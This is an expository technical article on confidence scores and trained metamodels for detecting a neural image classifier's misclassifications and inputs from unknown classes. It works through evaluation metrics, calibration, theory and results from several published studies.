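# Metamodels and confidence scores for detecting a neural classifier's errors and inputs from unknown classes

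## Confidence scores, metamodels and what each is asked to detect

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "lion" or "tiger", or a network packet "benign" or one of several kinds of attack. It returns a class even when the input is blurred or belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A user who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person, or to a slower system, needs a separate warning signal.

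Confidence scores and metamodels both indicate how far to trust a prediction from a classifier, called the base classifier. A confidence score is a number that a fixed formula computes from the base classifier's output probabilities, with no further training. A metamodel is a second model trained on signals from the base classifier. Metamodels take more work, since someone has to set aside labelled data for them and maintain a second model. It is still unclear when they are worth the extra work. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

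### Three scores from one output

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, fₙ into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Logits of 2.48, 1.95 and 0, for example, have exponentials of about 11.9, 7.0 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The exponential makes the probabilities sensitive to changes in the logits, so adding 1 to the top logit raises the top probability from 0.60 to 0.80.

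Most comparisons use one of three scores. The maximum softmax probability, also known as the softmax response, is the probability of the predicted class, maxₖ pₖ. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest, p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎. The entropy, in nats, is −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Unlike the other two scores, entropy is higher when the classifier is less confident, ranging from 0 when one class has all the probability to ln n when all n classes are equally likely.

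With two classes the three scores always put inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the top probability. With three or more they can disagree:

| Output probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The two outputs have the same maximum probability. The second is more certain when measured by the margin, because its runner-up is further behind, but less certain when measured by the entropy, because the first output nearly rules out one class and the second rules out none. Neither ordering is right in general. The margin suits a classifier that mostly errs by confusing two similar classes, and the entropy suits one whose errors occur when probability is spread over many classes.

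*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) lists a dozen or so formulas, including the Gini index, 1 − Σₖ pₖ². The index is 0.515 and 0.560 for the two outputs above, so it ranks them in the same order as entropy does. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence score" to mean only the margin.

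The practice of testing new detectors against the maximum softmax probability began with Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, they showed on images, text and speech that this score tends to be lower for wrong predictions and for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

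Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a learned alternative to the softmax score. They added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal representation, then trained a small scoring network to separate clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. This "abnormality module" outperformed the softmax score on every speech and digit test for which they report both. It closely resembles a metamodel, but it was trained to detect distorted inputs rather than the classifier's errors.

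### What a metamodel learns

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) describe the general form of a metamodel in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. The base classifier F maps an input x to a vector of class probabilities, ŷ = F(x). The metamodel G takes signals that F produces while processing x and returns a single number z, and a threshold on z determines whether the prediction is accepted. z has to separate doubtful predictions from safe ones, but it need not be a probability.

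Training G involves running F on labelled examples, recording whether each prediction matched the true label, and fitting an ordinary two-class model to those records. G therefore learns to predict whether F is right, without having to identify the correct class. F should not have been trained on these examples. A large network makes few errors on its training data, so a metamodel fitted to that data would have few failures to learn from, and they would differ from F's failures on new data.

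Whether a higher z indicates a correct prediction or an error is a convention that differs between papers, which causes confusion. Chen and colleagues train G to output the probability that the prediction is correct. Tran and colleagues code errors as 1 and correct predictions as 0, so their output rises with the chance of an error, although their text describes it as the probability that the prediction is correct.

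A black-box metamodel receives only the output probabilities, z = G(ŷ). A white-box metamodel also receives internal signals, z = G(h₁, …, hₘ), where hᵢ is the output of the i-th layer and hₘ = ŷ. The hope is that hidden layers retain information about the input that the final probabilities have lost. Some metamodels, such as those of Tran and colleagues, fit neither category because they receive the base classifier's input features, with various additions.

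Even a black-box metamodel can adjust its confidence for the predicted class, unlike the three scores, whose fixed formulas don't depend on which class each probability belongs to. If the base classifier errs more often when it predicts "tiger" than when it predicts "lion", G can return a lower confidence for "tiger" at 0.80 than for "lion" at 0.80.

A confidence score and a metamodel can differ very little. One method in the survey by Hasan and colleagues sorts the output probabilities, multiplies each by a coefficient, and clips the sum to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from the clipping, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, …) would give the maximum probability and (1, −1, 0, …) the margin. The method instead fits the coefficients to a record of right and wrong predictions, which makes it a very small black-box metamodel. This suggests that comparing scores with metamodels is about how much fitting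 helps, and with which signals.

### Three goals that papers mix

Evaluating a detector requires specifying which inputs it should flag and which it should accept. Papers in this area do this in three ways. In misclassification detection, all inputs come from known classes, and the detector should flag wrong predictions and accept correct ones. In open-set rejection, the detector should flag inputs from unknown classes and accept inputs from known classes, even those the classifier gets wrong. In mixed-pool detection, the test set contains inputs from both known and unknown classes, and the detector should accept correct predictions and flag everything else.

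Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a lion-or-tiger classifier that meets a leopard. Suppose that it also misreads one lion with great confidence. The required verdicts are then:

| Input and prediction | Misclassification detection | Open-set rejection | Mixed-pool detection |
|---|---|---|---|
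| Lion, predicted "lion" at 0.90 | accept | accept | accept |
| Lion, predicted "tiger" at 0.97 | flag | accept | flag |
| Leopard, predicted "tiger" at 0.60 | not in the test | flag | flag |

Misclassification detection should flag the misread lion, but under open-set rejection flagging it is a false alarm, because it belongs to a known class. The maximum softmax probability is 0.60 for the leopard and 0.90 and 0.97 for the lions, which is a perfect ordering for open-set rejection and exactly the wrong one for misclassification detection. A metamodel that had learned in training to flag the misread lion would score better on misclassification detection, but flagging it could lower the metamodel's score on open-set rejection.

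In the open-set test of Tran and colleagues, every input from a known class is labeled 0, including those the classifier gets wrong. These inputs make up half of the test and come from a set with five correct predictions for each wrong one, so about a sixth of the inputs that the detector should accept are misclassified.

Chen and colleagues use "out-of-domain task" differently, to mean mixed-pool detection, in which the metamodel should find all incorrect predictions in a single pool of known and unknown images. Results on the two tasks are not directly comparable, despite the similar names.

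Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is ambiguous on the same point. One passage describes the in-distribution examples as only those classified correctly, and another as all test examples. The first description fits their figures better. When they mixed test images with random noise, in-distribution examples made up 50% of the pool for a digit classifier with a 1.7% error rate, and 43% for a photograph classifier with a 20.7% error rate. The share was lower for the classifier with more errors, which suggests that they left the errors out. This would be a fourth arrangement, and easier than open-set rejection proper, because it removes the misclassified known inputs that look most like unknown ones.

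Kim and colleagues tested methods from each tradition on all three goals and found that a gain on one could come with a loss on another. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on an auxiliary set of irrelevant images, made photographs of house numbers far easier to separate from the known classes, but it also left more errors among the known inputs that the classifier accepted. Part of that increase came from a drop of 1.6 percentage points in the classifier's accuracy, so worse ranking by confidence does not explain all of it.

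The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection applies to inputs near the boundary between known classes, and novelty rejection to inputs far from the training data. The survey lists only a few works that try to combine the two.

### Measuring a ranking

Once the goal has fixed which inputs to flag, the usual measures look only at how the detector orders them. Ten inputs are enough to show how the measures work. Here they stand in order of an uncertainty score, the most uncertain first:

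| Rank | Uncertainty | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | known class, wrong prediction |
| 2 | 0.55 | unknown class |
| 3 | 0.48 | known class, correct prediction |
| 4 | 0.40 | known class, wrong prediction |
| 5 | 0.33 | known class, correct prediction |
| 6 | 0.25 | known class, correct prediction |
| 7 | 0.18 | known class, correct prediction |
| 8 | 0.10 | unknown class |
| 9 | 0.06 | known class, correct prediction |
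| 10 | 0.02 | known class, correct prediction |

In mixed-pool detection, four inputs should be flagged (ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8) and six are correct predictions that should not, which makes 24 pairs of one input from each group. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of those pairs in which the input to flag has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting half. The inputs at ranks 1 and 2 each rank above all six correct predictions, the one at rank 4 ranks above five, and the one at rank 8 ranks above two, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

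The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of inputs to flag that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the inputs to accept. It uses a single threshold instead of averaging over all of them. Tran and colleagues write it as TP@(TN=.95) and report it because security staff can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. In the toy list, a single false alarm would be one in six, which exceeds 5%, so the threshold has to sit above rank 3. At that threshold the detector catches two of the four inputs to flag, a rate of 0.50.

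Kim and colleagues report the complement of the detection rate, which is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones. This share can be high even when AUROC seems adequate. For the maximum softmax probability on house numbers, AUROC was 75%, but the detector accepted 86% of the unknown images and so detected about 14%.

The third measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that should be flagged, and recall is the share of inputs that should be flagged that the detector does flag. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list and average the precision at each input that should be flagged. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, which average 0.81. A random ordering scores roughly the share of test inputs that should be flagged, which is 0.40.

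The same ten scores look quite different under the other two goals:

| Goal | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Precision-recall area (random level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.83 (0.25) |
| Open-set rejection | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Mixed-pool detection | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.81 (0.40) |

The detector is the same in every row. It is very good at finding errors but barely better than chance at finding unknown classes, and the score on the mixed pool averages over that difference. The middle row has a zero because the input confidently placed at rank 1 is a misclassified one from a known class, so it counts as a false alarm in that row.

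Precision-recall area means little without its chance level because, unlike AUROC, it depends on how common the inputs to flag are. If each correct prediction in the toy list appeared ten times, AUROC for the mixed pool would stay at 0.79, but the precision-recall area would fall from 0.81 to 0.58. The precision-recall area also depends on whether the target is correct predictions or errors. For a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an area of almost 100% for finding correct predictions, where chance gives 95%, and 43% for finding errors, where chance gives 5%. AUROC was 93% in both cases.

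AUROC also has a weakness when the task is to find errors. Kim and colleagues point out that each base classifier makes its own errors, so detectors for two different classifiers have different errors to find. Suppose an improved classifier gets the input at rank 1 right, with all scores unchanged. Its AUROC for misclassification detection drops from 0.92 to 0.71, because the error that was easiest to find is gone. Kim and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a risk-coverage measure, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. This problem does not arise when a metamodel and a confidence score are evaluated on the same base classifier and test set, as they should be in any fair comparison.

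### Calibration is a different property

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 0.80 are correct. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) uses the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed accuracy. The ranking measures above do not depend on that gap.

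A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating correct predictions from errors, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.90 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't distinguish errors from correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5. A classifier that reports 0.99 for each correct prediction and 0.95 for each wrong one is badly overconfident about its errors but has an AUROC of 1. The second is better for deciding which predictions to reject. Ruggieri and Pugnana accordingly define a good confidence function only by how it orders predictions, requiring that a prediction with higher confidence not have a larger loss.

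Real classifiers show the same split. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average maximum probability of 91%, even though noise contains no digit. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. They also criticize the softmax score because wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average probability of 80%. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on a fifth of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 80%.

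Improving calibration does not necessarily improve detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any correction that preserves this order leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, which can reorder inputs. The two outputs from the start of this section both have a maximum probability of 0.60. At a temperature of 2, the first scores higher (0.49 against 0.46), while at a temperature of 0.5, the second does (0.82 against 0.74). In practice the effect can be slight. Chen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their image classifiers and found that AUROC was essentially unchanged, whether the training labels were clean or noisy.

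Softmax probabilities also cannot show that an input belongs to an unknown class. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a classifier that separates cows from camels and receives a picture of a screwdriver. Its probabilities for the two classes must sum to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "neither", however well it is calibrated on cows and camels. It can at most split the probability evenly, which it should also do for a photograph of a cow too blurred to recognise.

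## When extra signals can improve on a confidence score

A metamodel can beat a confidence score only by ranking the same predictions better. For misclassification detection, the best ranking orders inputs by the probability that the prediction is wrong, given everything the detector can observe. A metamodel's possible gain therefore depends on how closely the softmax score already follows that ranking.

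### The best possible ranking

Let s stand for all the signals available for an input. Let q(s) be the probability of an error among inputs with those signals, and let e be the classifier's overall error rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(s | wrong) / P(s | correct) = [q(s) / (1 − q(s))] × [(1 − e) / e]

The left side is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often these signals accompany errors than correct predictions. On the right, the first factor rises with q(s) and the second is the same for every input, so sorting by q(s) gives the same order as sorting by the likelihood ratio.

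By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rule that flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio catches the most errors of any rule with the same false-alarm rate. Any other rule flags some inputs with a lower ratio while accepting some with a higher one, and swapping them would catch more errors for the same number of false alarms. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, ranking by q(s) gives both the highest detection rate at 5% false alarms and the highest AUROC.

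The maximum softmax probability already gives this ranking if it is an increasing function of 1 − q(s) across all combinations of signals, since only the order matters. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, because some predictions made at 0.90 may be much more likely to be correct than others, and another signal may distinguish them.

### A thousand inputs at confidence 0.9

Suppose 1,000 inputs all receive a maximum softmax probability of 0.90. Each hidden layer has a probe, a small classifier trained on that layer's activations. For half of the inputs, all the probes agree with the final prediction, and 2% of those predictions are wrong. For the other half, at least one probe disagrees, and 18% of the predictions are wrong.

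| Hidden layers | Inputs | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Disagree | 500 | 90 | 410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The score is 0.9 for every input. It is perfectly calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, but it can't rank correct predictions above errors, so its AUROC is 0.50.

A metamodel that also receives the agreement signal can assign an error probability of 0.18 to the second half and 0.02 to the first. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction:

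- In 90 × 490 = 44,100 pairs, the wrong prediction has the higher error probability.
- In 90 × 410 + 10 × 490 = 41,800 pairs, the two tie.
- In 10 × 410 = 4,100 pairs, the correct prediction has the higher error probability.

Counting ties as half, AUROC is (44,100 + 20,900) / 90,000, or 0.72.

The gain is much smaller at a strict threshold. A false-alarm rate of 5% allows 45 false alarms, or 11% of the 410 correct predictions in the second half. If the detector flags inputs from that half at random, it catches 11% of the 90 errors there, or about 10 of the 100 errors overall, while the confidence score with random tie-breaking would catch 5.

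Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a "ranking error" that measures the same loss in terms of accuracy. When a fixed share of inputs is accepted, the ranking error is the accuracy under the ideal order minus the accuracy under the actual one. If agreement is the only thing that distinguishes these inputs, accepting half of them gives an accuracy of 98% under the ideal order and 90% under the confidence score's order, so the score's ranking error is 8 percentage points. The metamodel cannot correct the errors in the remaining 2%, because it only reorders predictions.

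Recalibrating the score alone would not help either, because all 1,000 inputs have a score of 0.90 and any function of that score would give them the same value. In experiments on image and language benchmarks, Rabanser and Papernot found that only calibrators that also used the classifier's internal features appreciably improved the ranking of inputs.

However, this example overstates the metamodel's benefit, because a real classifier's confidence varies widely across inputs. Suppose we add another 1,000 inputs at confidence 0.60, of which 400 are misclassified, and agreement carries no information about them. The confidence score alone now has an AUROC of 0.70, and adding the agreement signal raises it only to 0.73. The signal is as informative as before about the first thousand inputs, but most of the pairs that AUROC compares now include an input from the second thousand, where the signal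 contributes nothing.

### The cost of learning the ranking

Extra signals cannot make the best possible ranking worse, because a detector doesn't have to use them. But a trained metamodel only estimates q(s), and its estimate may rank inputs worse than the softmax score it is meant to replace.

A metamodel learns from held-out labelled examples that could have been used to train the classifier instead, so a fair assessment of the metamodel's benefit should account for the loss of that training data.

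q(s) is harder to estimate for an accurate classifier because there are fewer errors to learn from. Suppose agreement were a much weaker signal, with error rates of 9% when the layers agree and 11% when they disagree. The best possible AUROC for the first thousand inputs would then be 0.53. A held-out set with 100 inputs of each kind would contain, on average, 9 errors where the layers agree and 11 where they disagree. In more than a quarter of such sets, more errors would occur by chance where the layers agree. A metamodel that learned this reversed order would have an AUROC of 0.47, below the confidence score's 0.50.

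Ranking error rates of 9% and 11% correctly 95% of the time would take about 2,400 labelled inputs, including about 240 errors. If the rates were a tenth as large, 0.9% and 1.1%, it would take about 27,000 inputs, including about 270 errors. The number of errors required hardly changes, but a more accurate classifier makes them less often, so finding enough takes far more labelled inputs.

A white-box metamodel may use hundreds of weak signals instead of one, and each adds a chance to fit noise. Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, reduces this overfitting but also shrinks the weight on useful signals. Sampling noise also affects the evaluation. In Rabanser and Papernot's bound, the term for this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. A difference of 0.01 in AUROC on a test set with a few dozen errors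 is weak evidence that either method is better.

### A test of whether a signal adds anything

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether how a prediction changes when the image is altered slightly gives any information about errors that the original output lacks.

A consistency score compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on six mildly altered copies. The alterations are a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, faint blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered copies that keep the predicted class, and 1 minus the average change in the maximum softmax probability. It is a fixed formula like the other confidence scores, but it requires seven runs of the classifier instead of one.

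Each alteration moves an image's logits by some amount, called the displacement. Kalita and Singh prove that consistency is redundant if, among images with the same original logits, the displacements have the same distribution for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The probability of an error given the logits and the consistency signals then equals the probability given the logits alone, so by the Neyman-Pearson argument, no score that adds consistency can beat the best score computed from the logits.

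They also show why the condition might hold. The prediction changes only if the top logit loses its lead γ over another logit, which requires γ to be at most √2 times the length of the displacement vector. With the logits 2.48, 1.95 and 0 from the previous section, the lead is 0.53, so a displacement shorter than 0.37 cannot change the prediction. Whether a prediction changes thus depends partly on the lead, which the original output already contains, so only the displacement could add new information.

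To measure that contribution, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by the size of the lead. Within these groups, the displacement separated wrong from correct predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, and it beat chance in only 37 of the 84 runs. They skipped groups with fewer than five errors, so the most confident predictions had little influence on this figure.

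A separate check tested a case like the 1,000-input example on real data, using only predictions with a maximum probability of at least 0.90. It covered about 600 images per run, with only 15 errors among them. The share of an image's altered copies that kept the same predicted class had an AUROC of 0.508 for detecting these errors, barely better than chance. The gap between the top two logits had an AUROC of 0.773.

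Kalita and Singh also fitted a logistic model, in effect a very small metamodel, to the maximum softmax probability and the lead. Adding the share of copies that kept their class raised the model's AUROC by 0.001, while adding both that share and the change in confidence lowered it by 0.001. These tests are more informative than comparing the scores directly, because a score that performs worse alone can still be useful in combination. In the direct comparison, across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the consistency score averaged 0.819 and the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.876, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

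One use of altered images did beat the softmax score on clean data. Averaging the confidence over flipped and shifted copies raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. The original output already approximates a probability, and Kalita and Singh attribute the gain to a better estimate of it. The averaged outputs may also contain new information, since the test with displacements used different alterations. Averaging brought no gain on a more varied set of 13 models.

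#### When the output is misleading

The redundancy condition should fail when something has corrupted the original output, and it did fail when the images were noisy. The noise made the classifiers so overconfident that their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Adding the consistency signals to a model based on confidence then raised AUROC by 0.13. Blurring was the most useful alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise and so tends to change predictions that the noise caused.

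That gain required labelled examples of the same kind of noise. It fell to 0.009 when Kalita and Singh trained the combined model on clean images only, and to 0.002 when they trained it on every other family of corruption. Only training that included other types of noise preserved a substantial gain, of 0.067. When blur was the family left out of training, adding the consistency signals lowered AUROC by 0.046. The signals contained useful information about blurred images, but what the model had learned about the signals from other images did not apply to blurred ones.

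Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error, were the other exception. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. The softmax score did worse than chance because the attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class.

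Kalita and Singh then tried an attack that was also designed to keep predictions stable. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, it cut the consistency score's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the prediction also fell, from 98% to 6%. Wrong labels in the training data can also make the output misleading. Chen and colleagues tested this with probes.

### Why the argument changes for unknown classes

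The Neyman-Pearson lemma also identifies the best ranking for open-set rejection, but with a different likelihood ratio:

g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x)

The ratio p_O(x)/p_I(x) compares how likely the input x is under the unknown data with how likely it is under the known data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that this ratio gives the best AUROC, but that p_O is hard to obtain. A metamodel trained only on known classes has no data to estimate it from.

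Suppose the metamodel in the 1,000-input example has learned to flag disagreement between layers, and inputs from an unknown class arrive, also at confidence 0.90. If the layers disagree on 80% of them, against 50% of the known inputs, the metamodel separates unknown from known with an AUROC of 0.65. If they disagree on only 30%, the AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.50 it would get by ignoring the signal. The known data don't indicate which will happen.

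The softmax score has a related weakness. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) trace it to the fact that softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes. Suppose an input has true probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32 for two known classes and 0.20 for an unknown class. A perfect classifier for the known classes rescales the first two to 0.60 and 0.40. For a second input, with true probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, it gives 0.90 and 0.10. The second input receives the higher confidence even though it is far more likely to belong to the unknown class.

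Narasimhan and colleagues show that in this setting the best rule rejects an input when its maximum probability is above a threshold, the reverse of the usual practice. The threshold differs from input to input and depends on the probability of the unknown class, which the classifier does not provide, so rejecting inputs with high softmax scores instead of low ones would not necessarily work.

#### Combining the two rankings

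For mixed-pool detection, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, and Narasimhan and colleagues both find that the best score is a weighted sum:

s(x) = r(x) + μ g(x)

The first term, r(x), is the probability that the classifier is wrong if the input comes from a known class. With μ = 0, the formula gives the best misclassification detector, and as μ grows, it approaches the best detector of unknown classes. If the user can assign a loss to each outcome, μ is the extra loss from accepting an unknown input instead of rejecting it, multiplied by the ratio of unknown to known inputs.

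Franc and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two terms with an artificial problem in which they know every distribution, so there is no estimation error. The last column gives the error rate among accepted known inputs when the detector must accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones.

| Score | AUROC, unknown against known | Error rate among accepted known inputs |
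|---|---|---|
| r(x) only | 0.76 | cannot meet the limits |
| g(x) only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r(x) + 0.2 g(x) | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r(x) + μ g(x), with μ chosen for the limits | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The ideal misclassification detector is the worst of the four detectors at finding unknown inputs. A metamodel could therefore learn to detect misclassifications perfectly and still do badly in an open-set test. Detecting unknown inputs perfectly is not enough either, because g(x) alone accepts more errors than the combinations do. The paper's procedure for choosing μ also requires a validation set that includes unknown inputs.

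#### What known data alone can achieve

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method that learns only from known-class examples can guarantee a result close to the best combined detector, however many examples it has. This is because the same known-class data are compatible with many distributions of unknown inputs, and the best detector differs among them. They propose adding an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs, such as a log of what the classifier receives in use. A later section covers training with examples of unknowns.

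They call attempts that use neither such data nor assumptions "futile". It is true that no detector can be guaranteed to work without one or the other, but that doesn't determine how well a detector will work on a particular dataset. Many detectors assume, for instance, that unknown inputs produce unusual internal activations, and this is often true.

Experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues show how much the results depend on the assumption. They used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and took unknown images from eight other datasets. Their method combined the maximum softmax probability with a stand-in for the likelihood ratio, without training on any unknown images. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, and counted accepting an unknown image three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified one.

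One stand-in was a residual score, which measures how much of the network's internal representation lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. With this score, the combination beat the softmax score on five of the eight sets. On photographs of celebrities, for example, the area fell from 0.241 to 0.145. The combination did worse on the other three sets, including ImageNet-O, where the area rose from 0.325 to 0.378. With the other stand-in, which was based on the overall size of the internal representation, the combination did worse than the softmax score on all eight sets.

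Kalita and Singh also found that performance depended on the choice of signal. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the unknown data. The full consistency score had an AUROC of 0.841, below the 0.890 of the maximum softmax probability, but a version that used only added noise reached 0.910. They had not predicted that result, and on a second set of unknown images the noise version scored slightly lower than the softmax score, at 0.846 against 0.853.

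## Probes inside an image classifier, with clean and with noisy labels

A white-box metamodel should help most when the softmax output has lost information that the hidden layers still contain. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the same image classifier twice, once with correct labels and once with 30% of the labels wrong. Their metamodel performed only as well as the maximum softmax probability on the classifier trained with correct labels, but much better on the one trained with noisy labels.

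### Building the metamodel

The base classifier is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block adds its result to its input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Chen and colleagues divided the training images into 30,000 for the base classifier, 10,000 for the metamodel and 10,000 for tuning. They then took four steps:

1. They trained the ResNet on its 30,000 images and froze its weights.
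2. They ran the metamodel's 10,000 images through the ResNet and fitted a linear probe to each layer. The probe for layer i computes ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ), where hᵢ is the layer's output, and learns to predict the class of the image.
3. They recorded whether the ResNet's own prediction for each of these images matched the label.
4. They joined the probes' outputs into one long vector and trained a second model to predict that record. The probability it gives to "correct" is the confidence z.

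The layers are numbered up to 17, so the vector has about 170 entries, ten per layer. For the last step they tried logistic regression, which applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the entries, and gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A two-layer neural network did about as well as boosting.

The order of the entries matters for logistic regression. If the ten probabilities always came in the same class order, a weighted sum would score an even split between "cat" and "dog" halfway between a certain "cat" and a certain "dog", so it could never rate the split as less reliable than both. Yet logistic regression on the final probabilities alone matched the softmax score with clean labels, and Chen and colleagues describe entries by rank, such as the score of the class in second place. They apparently sorted the classes by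 the ResNet's final output, which lets a single weight on the first entry reproduce the maximum softmax probability.

### Which labels are wrong

The experiment has three conditions, and the names in the paper ("Noisy base / Clean meta" and so on) are easy to misread:

| Condition | ResNet's 30,000 labels | Metamodel and tuning labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean/clean | correct | correct | correct |
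| Noisy/clean | 30% wrong | correct | correct |
| Noisy/noisy | 30% wrong | 30% wrong | correct |

A wrong label is one of the other nine classes, picked at random. The noise cuts the ResNet's test accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%.

In the noisy/clean condition, the probes are trained on 10,000 correct labels that the ResNet never had. The probe on the last hidden layer is then a second classifier with better training labels, and those labels alone could explain any advantage it has over the softmax score. The noisy/noisy condition removes this difference in label quality, so it is the better test of whether the hidden layers contain useful information.

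It may seem odd that a metamodel can learn from such poor records at all. When 30% of the labels are wrong, many correct predictions go down as errors, and the apparent error rate is about 45% instead of 23%. But random noise leaves the ideal ranking alone. If a prediction has a true error probability q, it matches the noisy label with probability

0.7(1 − q) + (0.3/9)q ≈ 0.70 − 0.67q

This still falls steadily as q rises, so a metamodel that learned it perfectly would rank inputs in the same order as one trained on clean records. The argument assumes that the noise is independent of the image. Chen and colleagues present the noisy-label condition as a realistic model of crowdsourced labels, but people tend to mislabel confusing images, which are often the ones a classifier also gets wrong. Some of the errors that the metamodel has to find would then be missing from the records.

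### What the probes add

The table gives AUROC for misclassification detection and for a mixed pool, which also includes the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset, but the ResNet was not trained on any of its 100 classes.

| Method | Clean/clean | Noisy/clean | Noisy/noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misclassification detection* | | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
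| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Black-box, boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Probes, boosting | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| *Mixed pool* | | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Black-box, boosting | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
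| Probes, boosting | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, adding about 170 internal signals to the highest output probability does not improve error detection. With noise in both training sets, boosted probes reach an AUROC 0.14 higher than the softmax score does. Of this gain, 0.06 comes from refitting the output probabilities, which the black-box metamodel can also do, and 0.08 comes from the hidden layers. The ResNet trained on noisy labels makes about 2,260 errors on the test set, enough to keep the standard error of each AUROC below 0.01, so the gap is not due to sampling error.

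The result for logistic regression with clean labels is harder to explain. It reached only 0.88, although it could have matched the black-box version's 0.91 by putting zero weight on every hidden layer. Chen and colleagues tried other forms of regularisation but found no satisfactory answer. One possible cause is that they fitted the probes and the metamodel to the same 10,000 images. Early layers have thousands of activations, so a linear probe can fit its training images much better than new ones, and a metamodel trained on those outputs would give the probes too much weight. Fitting the probes on one half of the images and the metamodel on the other would test this.

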